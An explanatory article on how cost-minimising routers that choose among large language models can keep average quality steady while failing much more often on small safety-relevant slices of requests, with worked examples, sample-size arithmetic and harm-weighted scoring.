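# How a cost-minimising model router can lose quality that average scores do not show

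## What does a cost-minimising router do?

A model router is a program that chooses which of several large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, answers a request. Companies sell access to these models by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. The router sits between an application and the models, passes each request to one of them, and returns a single reply. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) points out that a router's models differ in ability and price, whereas a load balancer spreads traffic over interchangeable copies of one server. Microsoft sells a router called *model-router* through its Foundry cloud platform. It chooses among more than forty models, from the small gpt-5-nano up to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

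A router that chooses between two models, a cheap one and a strong one, is enough to explain most of what follows. The strong model costs more and gives better answers on at least some requests, though not necessarily all.

### Why operators route

Operators route because prices differ far more than average quality does. Taberner-Miller (2026), in *ParetoBandit*, tested a router on a pool of three models, with these average results on 1,824 test prompts:

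| Model | Cost per request | Average quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | $0.000029 | 0.793 |
| Mistral-Large | $0.00053 | 0.923 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | $0.015 | 0.932 |

According to Taberner-Miller, the most expensive model costs about 530 times as much as the cheapest. Prices also vary widely within a single company's catalogue. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50, a hundredfold difference. Elbakoury and colleagues compare sending everything to the most expensive model with hiring a senior architect who also renames files and sorts tickets.

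How much a router saves depends on ρ, the strong model's price divided by the cheap model's, and φ, the share of requests sent to the strong model. Elbakoury and colleagues show that spending falls by a factor of ρ / (φρ + 1 − φ) compared with always using the strong model. At a price ratio of 25, which they take from a hypothetical but realistic price list, sending 5% of requests to the strong model cuts the bill about elevenfold, and sending 2% cuts it about seventeenfold. The formula treats all requests as equally long, but hard requests are often longer. If the 2% of requests sent to the strong model each use a hundred times as many tokens as the others, the saving shrinks to a factor of about 1.5.

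### Three designs

A classifier reads the request, predicts how well each candidate model would do, and chooses one before any model answers. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, a survey by Moslem and Kelleher (2026), describes one such system, RouteLLM, which estimates the probability that the strong model's answer would beat the cheap model's. Its developers trained it on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models, and added labels from an AI judge. Microsoft also uses a classifier, which it trained on hundreds of thousands of examples to judge how demanding a prompt is from the latest message, the conversation history and any tool descriptions. According to Microsoft, the router's default setting considers every model whose quality is close to that of the best one for the prompt, for example within 1% to 2%, and chooses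 the most cost-effective. The Cost setting widens the band to around 5% to 6%, and the Quality setting ignores price.

A cascade asks the cheap model first and then checks the answer. If the answer seems good enough, the user gets it; if it looks doubtful, the system escalates, passing the request to the strong model. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) distinguishes a classifier's prediction of quality before an answer exists from a cascade's evaluation of an answer already written. Without a reliable evaluation, a cascade loses most of its benefit. It also pays for both models whenever it escalates. Suppose the cheap model costs 1 unit per request and the strong one 25. A cascade that escalates one request in five spends 1 + 0.2 × 25 = 6 units on average, against 5.8 for a classifier that sends the same fifth straight to the strong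 model. The difference in money is small, but each escalated user also waits for two models in turn.

A bandit learns from live results. It tries options, observes a reward only for the option it chose, and shifts towards the options that earned the highest rewards. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", because a gambler facing a row of machines can learn their payouts only by playing them. Taberner-Miller's router is a contextual bandit, which also uses features of each request to make its choice. It condenses each prompt into 26 numbers and picks a model by weighing expected quality, uncertainty and price. After the answer, sometimes hours later, it receives a quality score and the actual cost, and revises its quality estimate for the chosen model. This lets it adjust when a provider changes its prices or a model gets worse, whereas a classifier with fixed training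 keeps applying its old estimates.

A router that learns this way gets only bandit feedback, meaning that it receives the chosen model's result but not what the other models would have answered. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, observe that developers instead train most routers on complete records, in which every candidate model has answered every prompt. To match live conditions, they hid every score in such records except the chosen model's. Complete records are affordable for a fixed test set, but Taberner-Miller notes that querying every model in the pool for each live prompt would multiply the cost by the number of models.

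Real systems often mix the designs. In an example from Moslem and Kelleher, a classifier makes the initial choice and a threshold triggers escalation afterwards.

### The two objectives

Every one of these routers needs some way to trade quality against money. In the most common rule, the router computes a score for each model m on the request x and picks the model with the highest:

score(m, x) = q(m, x) − λ · c(m, x)

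q(m, x) is the quality the router expects from model m on request x, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, and c(m, x) is the cost it expects, in dollars or a rescaled unit. The cost weight, λ (lambda), sets how much quality the router will give up to save one unit of cost. At λ = 0, cost has no influence, and as λ grows, the choice moves towards cheaper models. Both q and c are estimates when the router chooses, and Dekoninck and colleagues found cost easier to estimate than quality.

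Dekoninck and colleagues illustrate the rule with two models that cost 0.9 and 1, and a cost weight of 1. On mathematics, the expected qualities are 0.8 and 0.5, so the scores are −0.1 and −0.5 and the router picks the cheaper model. On code, the qualities are reversed, so the scores are −0.4 and −0.2 and the router picks the more expensive model. On general questions, the qualities are 0.8 and 0.9, so both scores are −0.1 and the router chooses between the models at random in a fixed proportion.

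The choice between two models flips when λ equals the difference in their expected quality divided by the difference in their cost. *CodeRescue* (2026), a paper about a router that helps coding agents recover from failed attempts, gives this formula. On the averages in the table above, moving from Llama to Mistral gains 0.130 in quality for about $0.0005, so the upgrade is worth its price at any λ below roughly 260 per dollar. Moving from Mistral to Gemini gains 0.009 for about $0.0145, which is worth it only if λ is below about 0.6 per dollar. A router that used only these averages would send every request to Mistral at any λ between those two values. It would have reason to use more than one model at a given λ if its estimates varied from request to request.

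Operators tend to think in budgets more than in exchange rates, and the other usual objective starts from a budget:

maximise E[q(m(x), x)] subject to E[c(m(x), x)] ≤ B

Here m(x) is the model the router picks for request x, E[…] is the average over all requests, and B is the most the operator will spend per request on average (half a cent in Taberner-Miller's example). A single request may cost more than B as long as the average does not.

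The two objectives are closely related. Dekoninck and colleagues proved that for any budget B, there is a value of λ for which picking the highest score, with the right random tie-breaking, achieves the best average estimated quality possible within the budget. If the estimates are wrong, the guarantee does not apply to the quality of the actual answers. A tighter budget corresponds to a larger λ. An operator can find the matching value on past data and then either fix it or let it vary. In Taberner-Miller's router, part of the cost weight rises when recent spending exceeds the ceiling and falls when spending is below it.

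Elbakoury and colleagues state the problem the other way round, and their version is literally cost-minimising. The router must minimise average cost while keeping average quality at or above a floor, typically 95% to 99% of what the most capable model would score on the same traffic. This floor applies to the average, whereas Microsoft's bands of 1% to 2% or 5% to 6% apply to each prompt separately.

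Values of λ from different papers are not comparable. For example, *R2-Router* (Xue, Lou and colleagues, 2026) multiplies quality by (1 − λ) and cost by λ, with λ between 0 and 1. A λ of 0.5 there weighs quality and cost equally, which is a cost weight of 1 in the formula above. The meaning of λ also depends on the units of cost.

All of this requires a numerical score for quality. The score can come from an AI judge (another language model that grades the answer), from users' ratings, or from task completion, such as whether a program runs correctly or an answer matches the known solution. In Taberner-Miller's experiments, the judge, DeepSeek-R1, graded reasoning (40% of the score), instruction following (30%) and communication (30%). Wei and colleagues used exact matches where the task had a correct answer, and GPT-4's ratings for more open-ended tasks. AI judges make errors, so developers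 check them against human assessments. Xue and colleagues had 30 expert annotators assess 500 answers, then chose the one of four candidate judges that agreed with them best, with a correlation of 0.82 (1 would be perfect agreement).

### Averages, slices and the tail

An aggregate metric for a router is a single score averaged over all requests, with each request counting equally. It is usually the average quality score or the percentage of correct answers. Benchmarks sometimes average differently. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), a large test suite for routers, computes accuracy within each of its datasets and then averages those accuracies, so a request in a small dataset counts for more than one in a large dataset.

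The company could also calculate punctuality for the airport line alone. A subset like this, whose members share a property, is called a slice. A router's traffic can be sliced by task (such as translation or programming), by language, or by risk (such as questions about drug doses), and one request can belong to several slices.

The few journeys that the company runs on nights of heavy snow belong to the tail, the rare cases that together make up a small share of the total. In a router's traffic, the tail might include questions in a language that few users speak, or an unusual legal problem. A tail request is rare, but it need not be difficult. Unlike the tail, a slice can be large. In an assistant for programmers, for example, programming questions make up most of the traffic.

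### The quality–cost curve

Researchers usually report a router's performance as a curve, with average quality on the vertical axis and average or total cost on the horizontal. For each of several values of λ, they run the router on a whole set of test requests and plot the resulting quality and cost as one point. The curve runs from settings where cost barely affects the choice of model to settings where the router uses the cheapest models for nearly everything. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (2026) describes this method as standard practice and plots its own curves over 100 budgets.

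The R2-Router paper is a typical recent example. Xue and colleagues collected 30,968 requests from six existing benchmarks and recorded answers from 15 models under 16 length limits. Their router chooses a length limit along with a model, because a strong model told to be brief can cost less than its usual price suggests. They varied λ from 0 to 1 and plotted average quality against total cost for their router and its competitors. Their main result compares the routers at a single average quality, 0.8, which their router reached at a quarter to a fifth of the cost the competing routers needed. They also summarised each curve by the area under it, its highest point, and the lowest cost at which the router matches the most accurate single model.

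Each model used without a router is a single point on such a plot, and the router's curve can fill the gaps between these points. When it spent an average of $0.00023 per request, Taberner-Miller's router sent 56% of prompts to Llama and 44% to Mistral, and reached 92% of Gemini's average quality at 2% of its cost. Wei and colleagues moved along their curve by raising the weight on cost from 0.2 to 0.8, which cut average cost by about four fifths while the average score declined gradually.

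Some reported differences between routers are much smaller. *Routing Should Pay for Itself* (2026) plots curves for four benchmarks. On one of them, the new router's quality peaks at 0.8084, at 86% of the best single model's cost, while the strongest competitor's peaks at 0.8062, at 93% of that cost.

An operator still has to choose a point on the curve. LLMRouterBench singles out the setting with the highest average accuracy, regardless of cost, and the cheapest setting whose average accuracy is at least as high as that of the best single model.

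## How can the average hold steady while some requests get much worse answers?

An average gives each slice influence in proportion to its size. If every request belongs to exactly one slice, the average quality is

Q = Σ wₛ · qₛ

Here wₛ is the share of requests in slice s, qₛ is the average quality of the answers to them, and Σ means adding up over all slices. Suppose the router starts sending more requests to the cheap model while the mix of requests stays the same. The average then changes by

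ΔQ = Σ wₛ · Δqₛ

where Δ stands for a change. A large loss on a small slice is therefore small in the sum. If safety-relevant requests make up 0.5% of traffic and their success rate falls by 38 percentage points, the average loses 0.005 × 0.38 = 0.0019. If routine requests make up 95%, a gain of only 0.2 percentage points on them adds 0.95 × 0.002 = 0.0019, which cancels the loss exactly.

### An invented example

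The numbers in this example are invented, and later sections reuse them. An assistant receives 100,000 requests a day, and each answer either succeeds or fails. The router used to send every request to the strong model and now sends every request to the cheap one. (The next section explains how a router that learns from results can end up doing this.)

| Slice | Requests a day | Success rate, strong | Success rate, cheap | Failures a day, strong | Failures a day, cheap | Effect on the average |
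|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95,000 | 0.90 | 0.905 | 9,500 | 9,025 | +0.00475 |
| Hard reasoning | 4,500 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 900 | 1,350 | −0.00450 |
| Safety-relevant | 500 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 10 | 200 | −0.00190 |
| All | 100,000 | 0.8959 | 0.8943 | 10,410 | 10,575 | −0.00165 |

The average falls by less than 0.2 percentage points, while safety failures rise from 10 to 200 a day.

The cheap model's average is 99.8% of the strong model's, so this router would meet even a 99% quality floor, the strictest that Elbakoury and colleagues consider typical. Even if the cheap model failed every safety-relevant request, its average would be 0.8913, still 99.5% of the strong model's.

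The average can also rise while safety gets worse. Suppose the router sends hard reasoning requests to the strong model but sends safety-relevant requests to the cheap one along with the routine traffic. The average is then 0.8988, higher than the strong model's 0.8959, but there are still 200 safety failures a day. A router that sent only routine requests to the cheap model would score 0.9007 and keep safety failures at 10 a day. If the strong model costs 25 times as much as the cheap one and all requests are equally long, that router would cost 2.2 units per request, compared with 1 for the cheap model alone and 25 for the strong model alone. Most of the saving is therefore available without the extra safety failures, if the router can distinguish routine requests from the rest.

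### Cancellation in real measurements

*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found the same pattern in forecasts for patients with Alzheimer's disease. Each forecast is a range that should contain the patient's actual outcome a target percentage of the time. The ranges met that target across all patients, but fell short for the high-risk subgroup in 57 of the 68 combinations of subgroup, model and target that the paper audited. The average shortfall across demographic subgroups was zero, but the ranges missed the target by about 5 percentage points for patients aged 80 or over and by up to 9 for patients with little education.

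The kind of request that loses the most quality can be a common one. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) studied compression, which makes a model cheaper to run by storing it less precisely or removing parts of it. A model's overall preference for stereotyped answers could stay stable while the preference grew for some demographic groups and shrank for others. On factual questions, compressed models lost proportionally more of their accuracy on well-known subjects than on obscure ones. A loss in any small group of requests can go unnoticed in an average, so an operator has to measure the groups separately to find out which ones have lost quality.

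Measuring quality on a subset of requests requires knowing which requests belong to it. An average can hide consistent failure on a subset that nobody has labelled, a problem researchers call hidden stratification. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) gives the example of a medical imaging system that is accurate overall but keeps missing a rare, aggressive cancer.

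### How many graded answers would reveal the loss?

Scores vary by chance, so an operator needs enough graded answers to tell a real change from noise. By convention, a test should have at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (its significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (its power). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for the number of answers this takes. For answers that succeed or fail, and a separate random sample of requests for each model, it becomes

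n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of graded answers per model, p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 7.85 comes from the 5% and 80% standards. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference requires about four times as many answers.

In the example, the two averages are so close that detecting the difference requires grading about 540,000 requests per model, more than five days of traffic for each. In the safety slice, where the success rates are 0.98 and 0.60, about 15 requests per model are enough. One request in 200 is safety-relevant, so an operator who grades requests at random would need to grade about 3,000 per model to find those 15. Sampling more from the slice (stratified sampling) would reduce the grading further.

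The figure of 15 is on the low side, because the formula relies on an approximation that is poor for small samples. An exact test needs about 18. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing whether language models are fair, runs no significance test on any slice with fewer than 25 pairs of prompts. The number is also this small only because the loss is so large:

| Cheap model's success rate on safety requests (strong model: 0.98) | Graded safety answers needed per model | Requests graded at random to find them |
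|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 15 | 3,000 |
| 0.90 | 135 | 27,000 |
| 0.95 | about 590 | about 117,000 |

A fall from 0.98 to 0.95 would still more than double the number of safety failures, from 10 to 25 a day.

Typical test sets are too small for either comparison. Miller suggests that new test sets should have at least 1,000 questions, about enough to detect a 3-percentage-point difference in his example. With the invented traffic mix, 1,000 questions would include about five safety-relevant ones, and the average would have a margin of error of about ±1.9 percentage points, more than ten times the change in that invented example. *PolyRoute* (2026), a routing benchmark covering twelve languages, has 322 test items, or about 26 per language. If two systems' results differ on a quarter of the items in one language, their accuracies must be 34 percentage points apart for the benchmark to separate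 them reliably at the stricter 1% significance level. For that reason, it does not rank systems by language.

Grading both models on the same requests reduces the number needed, because only requests where one model succeeds and the other fails show which is better. If such requests make up 10% of traffic, detecting the change in the example's average takes about 290,000 requests. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) used this approach on about 20,000 test questions to detect a drop of 0.29 percentage points in a compressed model. The drop was easier to detect because the compressed and original models' results differed on only 4.2% of the questions. A live router doesn't produce such pairs by itself, since only the chosen model answers.

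Kübler and colleagues also compared ways of combining results from several tasks. In their simulations, pooling all the questions worked best when every task got worse, and testing the task with the clearest drop worked best when only one did. In one compressed model, overall accuracy fell by 0.11 percentage points. If quality had not changed, a drop at least that large would occur 21% of the time, so the pooled test gave little evidence of a loss. The clearest-drop test gave stronger evidence, since a result at least as extreme as the one it found would occur only 1.4% of the time. However, the paper tested 17 variants, so that single result could be chance.

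A change in the mix of requests can also hide a small change in quality. If hard reasoning grew from 4.5% to 6% of requests and routine requests shrank by the same amount, the strong model's average would fall by 0.0015 with no change in any of its answers. That is almost as large as the drop in the example when the cheap model takes over.

Few operators would try to detect a change this small. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises choosing a sample large enough to detect the smallest change that would alter a decision. An operator who would act only on a drop of 1 percentage point or more in the average needs about 15,000 graded answers per model. With a sample of that size, the change in the example would usually be indistinguishable from noise.

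Failing to find a difference does not prove that quality held. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) describes a separate statistical test for whether it did. The evaluator states in advance how large a change would be acceptable, then tests whether the real change is smaller. With a margin of 1 percentage point on the average and enough data, the cheap model in the example would correctly pass, because the two averages are that close. Measuring the average more precisely would therefore not reveal the safety failures.

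### Does a small slice deserve a small weight?

An operator could object that a slice with 0.5% of the requests should have 0.5% of the influence. Counting every request once treats all users alike, and the cheap model answers 475 more routine requests successfully each day than the strong model. Overall, 165 more answers out of 100,000 fail each day, but if the strong model costs 25 times as much, the operator saves 96% of the bill, which could look like an excellent bargain.

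This reasoning works if all failures are about equally bad. A score from 0 to 1 builds in that assumption, because no answer can lose more than one point. Advice to take a dangerous dose of a drug loses the same one point as a useless meeting summary.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they combine several outcomes, such as death, stroke and a repeat operation, into one measure of whether a treatment works. According to *Weighted analysis of composite endpoints with simultaneous inference for flexible weight constraints*, critics object that less important events can dominate these measures because they happen more often. *Delphi-Consensus Weights for Ischemic and Bleeding Events* cites a finding that, in 70% of trials using a combined yes-or-no measure, the outcomes differed in importance. One remedy is to weight each event by its severity.

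A router's operator can do the same with a harm-weighted average:

H = 1 − Σ wₛ · hₛ · fₛ

Here fₛ is the failure rate in slice s, and hₛ is how many ordinary failures one failure in that slice counts as. If every hₛ is 1, H is the ordinary average. If one safety failure counts as 50 ordinary ones, the strong model scores 0.891 and the cheap model 0.796, a fall of about 0.095, compared with 0.00165 in the unweighted average. Detecting the larger fall takes about 4,700 graded answers per model, and detecting the smaller one takes 540,000. H can drop below 0 when the weights are large. Dividing the weighted failures by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1, and the fall is then about 0.076.

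A single weight for a whole slice is crude, because some failures within it are worse than others. Refusing to answer a harmless question about medicines is a much less serious failure than recommending an overdose. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026), a paper about software that transcribes images of text, gives each error its own severity, from 0 for a cosmetic slip to 1 for a false reading that looks normal. One line of 35 characters contained six errors, an ordinary error rate of 0.171, but the severity-weighted rate was only 0.054 because most of the errors were minor.

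### Who sets the weights?

The safety weight of 50 is a judgement, and an operator could choose another. In the example, the harm-weighted score falls by 0.0019 times the safety weight, minus a fixed 0.00025 for the net gain on the other two slices. The fall is 0.019 at a weight of 10 and 0.19 at a weight of 100, and it exceeds 1 percentage point at any weight above about 5.4. The cheap model scores lower at any weight above 0.13, so the choice of weight here affects the size of the loss much more than its direction.

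In other cases, which model scores higher depends on the weight. If the cheap model's success rate on routine requests were 0.92 instead of 0.905, it would beat the strong model on the ordinary average by 0.0126. With harm weights, the two models would tie at a safety weight of about 7.6, so the cheap model would still be ahead at 5 but behind at 10. An operator who had seen the results could therefore pick a weight to justify either model, which is a reason to fix the weight beforehand. If the operator sets the weight alone, the company that decides how bad a failure is also pays for the model that would prevent it.

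*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) offers a medical precedent for weighting errors by severity. Physicians rated how much harm could follow from each of 4,249 possible actions in realistic consultations. Because such ratings are noisy, a harm counted as severe only if three physicians agreed that it was. The benchmark weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1, 8 and 24. The researchers chose these weights because nearby values changed the ranking of models little. That makes the ranking more dependable, but it does not show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. With a safety weight of 24, the score in the invented example would fall by 0.045.

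The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) bases its weights more directly on harm. Its *Patient Safety Indicator 90 (PSI 90)* (2025), a score for hospitals, weights each kind of event by how often it happens, how likely it is to cause further harm, and how bad that harm is from the patient's point of view. AHRQ estimated the harm weights from two years of insurance claims. For example, the harm weight is 0.308 for a pressure ulcer and 0.138 for a lung collapse caused by treatment.

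Experts and the people affected can disagree about severity. *Making Sense of Composite Endpoints in Clinical Research* explains that expert panels usually set the weights for clinical trials, and gives an example in which death counts as 1, a stroke as 0.47 and a heart attack as 0.38. *Are component endpoints equal?* reports a study in which a large majority of patients rejected equal weights, and more than half considered avoiding a major stroke more important than avoiding death.

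Asking an AI judge to rate severity is cheaper than asking people, but the ratings can differ. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) compared the quality scores, from 0 to 100, that people and language models gave to texts with different kinds of error. When an image accompanied the text, people scored texts with colour errors about 20 points lower than those with age errors. The scores from OpenAI's GPT-4o did not differ significantly between the two.

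## When does a bandit settle on the cheapest model?

The simplest kind of bandit ignores what a request contains. It keeps a running average of each model's quality scores, subtracts λ times the model's cost, and sends the next request to the model with the higher result, except when it occasionally tries the other. Because it treats every request alike, it ends up sending almost all of them to one model, and the cost weight λ determines which.

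Suppose that in the three-slice example the strong model has a cost of 1 on some rescaled measure and the cheap model a cost of 0.1. Across all traffic, the strong model's success rate is higher by 0.00165 and its cost by 0.9. The bandit therefore switches to the cheap model once λ exceeds 0.00165 / 0.9, or about 0.002. A router that could identify every request's slice would do the same division for each slice:

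| Requests | Strong model's advantage in success rate | λ above which the cheap model wins |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic together | 0.00165 | about 0.002 |
| Routine | −0.005 | wins at any λ |
| Hard reasoning | 0.10 | about 0.11 |
| Safety-relevant | 0.38 | about 0.42 |

With costs of 1 and 0.04, which match the 25-to-1 price ratio used earlier, the thresholds barely change.

When λ is between 0.002 and 0.42, the bandit sends safety-relevant requests to the cheap model only because it cannot distinguish them from other requests. Above 0.42, it would send them there even if it could distinguish them perfectly.

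The bandit also settles quickly. At λ = 0.3, the penalty for the strong model's extra cost is 0.27, so the cheap model leads by about 0.268. By the sample-size formula in the previous section, detecting a lead that large takes roughly 20 graded answers per model, compared with 540,000 to find out which model succeeds more often. There is about an 18% chance that the 40 requests needed for both models include at least one that is safety-relevant.

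If a router cannot tell requests apart, sending them all to the cheap model is optimal under the stated objective. The objective is at fault, because the 190 additional safety failures a day count as a loss of only 0.0019, against a saving worth 0.27.

Adding harm weights to the reward is only a partial fix. If one safety failure counts as much as 50 ordinary ones, this bandit switches to the cheapest model at a λ of about 0.105. To keep the strong model at λ = 0.3, it would need a safety weight above about 142, and it would then send all routine requests to the strong model too. A router that could identify the slices would keep safety-relevant requests on the strong model at λ = 0.3 without any extra weight.

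### A rule that uses the request

Taberner-Miller's router uses the content of each request, so it could in principle send different slices to different models. For each model a and request x, it computes

score(a, x) = θₐ · x + α √(xᵀ Aₐ⁻¹ x) − (λ₀ + λₜ) · cₐ

and picks the model with the highest score.

The first term is the expected quality. A small language model turns the prompt into 384 numbers, a statistical procedure condenses these to 25, and the router adds a constant to make a list of 26, called x. Each candidate model has its own 26 coefficients, θₐ. The router multiplies each number in x by its coefficient and adds up the results. It finds the coefficients by ridge regression, which fits the model's past quality scores while keeping the coefficients small.

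The second term is an exploration bonus. The matrix Aₐ summarises the prompts that model a has already answered, and the bonus is larger for prompts unlike them. This makes the router more likely to try a model whose quality on such prompts is uncertain. The experiments use a small α, 0.01, and the bonus shrinks as results accumulate.

The third term is the cost penalty. The static weight, λ₀, is 0.3 by default, and the dynamic weight, λₜ, depends on recent spending. The cost, cₐ, is on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase in price adds a third of a unit. This greatly compresses the differences in price. Using average quality alone, and leaving out the bonus, the three models score as follows:

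| Model | Cost on the log scale | Score at a total weight of 0 | Score at 0.3 | Score at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0.793 | **0.793** | **0.793** |
| Mistral-Large | 0.333 | 0.923 | 0.823 | 0.790 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.583 | 0.932 | 0.757 | 0.699 |

Gemini leads until the total weight reaches about 0.04, Mistral leads from there to about 0.39, and Llama leads above that. At the default static weight of 0.3, a router with only these averages would settle on Mistral, the middle-priced model. Adding a dynamic weight of about 0.09 would move it to Llama, the cheapest. With estimates for each request, Gemini could still win at 0.3 on prompts where its estimate exceeds Mistral's by more than 0.075.

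The default static weight of 0.3 may not have applied in all the experiments. Taberner-Miller describes the router as maximising quality alone when the budget is too large to limit its choices, which fits a static weight of 0 better.

### The part of the weight that follows spending

After each request, the router updates a smoothed measure of spending, made up of 95% of its previous value and 5% of the latest cost. It then changes the dynamic weight by

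0.05 × (smoothed spending / B − 1)

where B is the budget per request, and keeps the result between 0 and 5.

One expensive answer can affect many later requests. Suppose a router is exactly on a budget of $0.00066, one of those used in the experiments, and its dynamic weight is 0. An average Gemini answer costs $0.015, about 23 times the budget, and raises the weight to about 0.05. Because the smoothed cost falls only gradually, the weight keeps rising to about 0.38 even if the next 14 requests all go to Llama. It returns to 0 only after 35 requests to Llama.

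The paper combines this penalty with a price ceiling. According to its pseudocode, whenever the dynamic weight is above 0, the router considers only models whose price is at most

highest price in the pool / (1 + λₜ)

Dividing by any number greater than 1 puts the ceiling below the highest price, so the router cannot choose the most expensive model for any request, however small the dynamic weight and however much better its answer would be. In the example above, one Gemini answer would rule out Gemini for the next 35 requests. Mistral's price per token is less than a fifth of Gemini's, so it would be excluded only at a weight above about 4.6. In a router with two models, any positive dynamic weight would leave only the cheaper one.

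The rest of the paper is not fully consistent with the pseudocode. The main text repeats the formula and applies it to the price per token, but also describes the ceiling as independent of the dynamic weight, which contradicts the formula. An appendix states that the ceiling applies to the actual cost of each request. The same appendix explains that the router cannot calculate this cost in advance, because it depends on the length of the answer.

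In the results, the router still sent some requests to Gemini under budgets that limit spending. This is consistent with the pseudocode, since the dynamic weight can return to 0 between expensive answers. Under a tight budget, however, the weight would probably stay positive most of the time. The documentation for ParetoBandit, the software that accompanies the paper, lists hard, soft and adaptive budget-control modes. The paper uses "adaptive" for the combination of ceiling and penalty, so the soft mode presumably applies only the penalty. An operator can check an installation by searching its logs for requests that reached the most expensive model while the dynamic weight was positive.

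If the pseudocode is accurate, what the router spent on the previous few dozen requests may keep a safety-relevant request from reaching the strong model, and better quality estimates would not solve that problem.

### How a rare slice inherits its neighbours' estimate

The router can give two requests different quality estimates only if their 26 numbers differ. Suppose questions about dangerous drug combinations produce almost the same numbers as routine questions about medicines. The formula then gives both almost the same quality estimate. Most past results for these questions come from the routine ones, so those results largely determine the estimate for questions about dangerous combinations.

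Suppose 5% of the requests in such a group are safety-relevant, ten times their share of all traffic, and the rest are routine. With the success rates from the three-slice example, the strong model succeeds on 90.4% of the group and the cheap model on about 89.0%. If the strong model costs 1 and the cheap model 0.1, the router sends the whole group to the cheap model once λ exceeds about 0.016. At λ = 0.3, the router would keep the group on the strong model only if at least about 71% of its requests were safety-relevant.

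Reducing 384 numbers to 25 could cause this kind of overlap. The reduction uses principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which a sample of prompts varies most, in this case about 46,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. A property that only a few prompts share adds little to that variation, so the procedure can discard it. ParetoBandit's documentation suggests that operators with medical, legal or programming traffic may want to repeat the procedure on their own prompts.

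Even if a rare slice has distinctive numbers, the router has few results to learn from. Taberner-Miller's router multiplies the weight of old results by 0.997 with each new request, so that it can react when a model changes. Its memory is then equivalent to about 333 recent requests. If one request in 200 is safety-relevant, that memory contains fewer than two such requests on average, divided among all the models.

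Taberner-Miller's test prompts came from nine public benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics, programming, common sense and factual knowledge. It is still not known how well the 26 numbers separate safety-relevant requests in live traffic.

Mathematical guarantees for bandits do not establish when a bandit settles on the cheapest model either, because they concern total regret, the cumulative shortfall compared with always making the best choice. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) cites a standard result that, for routers with linear estimates, regret grows no faster than a constant times √(d K T log(T/d)). Here d is the number of features, K the number of models and T the number of requests.

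In the three-slice example at λ = 0.3, sending every safety-relevant request to the cheap model adds only 0.005 × (0.38 − 0.27) = 0.00055 to the regret per request. With 26 features, two models and a constant of 1, that regret would stay within the bound for about 3 billion requests, or nearly 90 years at 100,000 a day. A real bandit may learn much faster than this worst-case bound guarantees.

Sridhar and colleagues' proofs also assume that each model's true expected reward follows a formula of the chosen type, which for a linear router is a weighted sum of the features. A small cluster of unusual requests may not fit such a formula. If two kinds of request have identical features, regret measures the router only against the best single choice for both kinds together, so making that choice adds no regret even if another model would be better for one kind.

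### Bandits that kept using several models

Request features can prevent a router from sending everything to one model. *OrcaRouter* (Bao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial router that chooses among ten models and subtracts a cost penalty from quality. When its developers removed the request features and left only an average for each model, the router sent every request to DeepSeek-chat. With the features, their best-scoring version used all ten models and sent DeepSeek-chat about 32% of requests. They had fitted that version to complete records from the test benchmark itself, so the result is better evidence of what the features make possible than of what a live bandit would learn.

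DeepSeek-chat was the best single model in the pool on the benchmark's score, which combines accuracy and cost. A router that uses no request features therefore settles on the model with the best average trade-off between the two, which may not be the cheapest.

Bao and colleagues also trained four bandits from scratch, showing each only the result of the model it chose. One, which explores using a random method called Thompson sampling, sent 72.8% of requests to a single model and used only about two models in all. Another spread its requests over all ten models, sending no more than about 16% to any one. It scored 69.8, slightly below the 70.3 from sending everything to DeepSeek-chat. A router that uses many models therefore isn't necessarily matching requests to the right ones.

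Tsai and Tran (2026), in *Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB*, tested a bandit that estimates rewards with a neural network, which can capture non-linear patterns. They replayed 36,497 recorded requests with 11 models to choose from. Their reward multiplies quality by a factor that falls as cost rises:

reward = quality × exp(−λ · cost)

Including cost in the reward did not make this bandit settle on the cheapest model. It earned an average reward of about 0.59 to 0.61, compared with 0.51 to 0.53 for always using the cheapest model. It spent about a third as much as a reference that always chose the highest-quality model, but its quality was noticeably lower. The average reward does not show whether particular slices of requests did worse.

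Multiplying instead of subtracting makes little difference in the three-slice example. With costs of 1 and 0.1, a bandit that ignores the request would still switch at about 0.002. A router that chose separately for each slice would switch at about 0.15 for hard reasoning and about 0.55 for safety-relevant requests.

### Overuse of strong models

With loose budgets, learned routers often make the opposite mistake. *When LLM Routers Overpay* studied routers that pick the highest-scoring model within a budget for each request. On RouterBench, a benchmark with recorded results from 11 models, several routers sent almost every request to GPT-4 once the budget allowed it. An ideal router, which knew every result in advance and chose the cheapest of equally good models, would have used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of requests.

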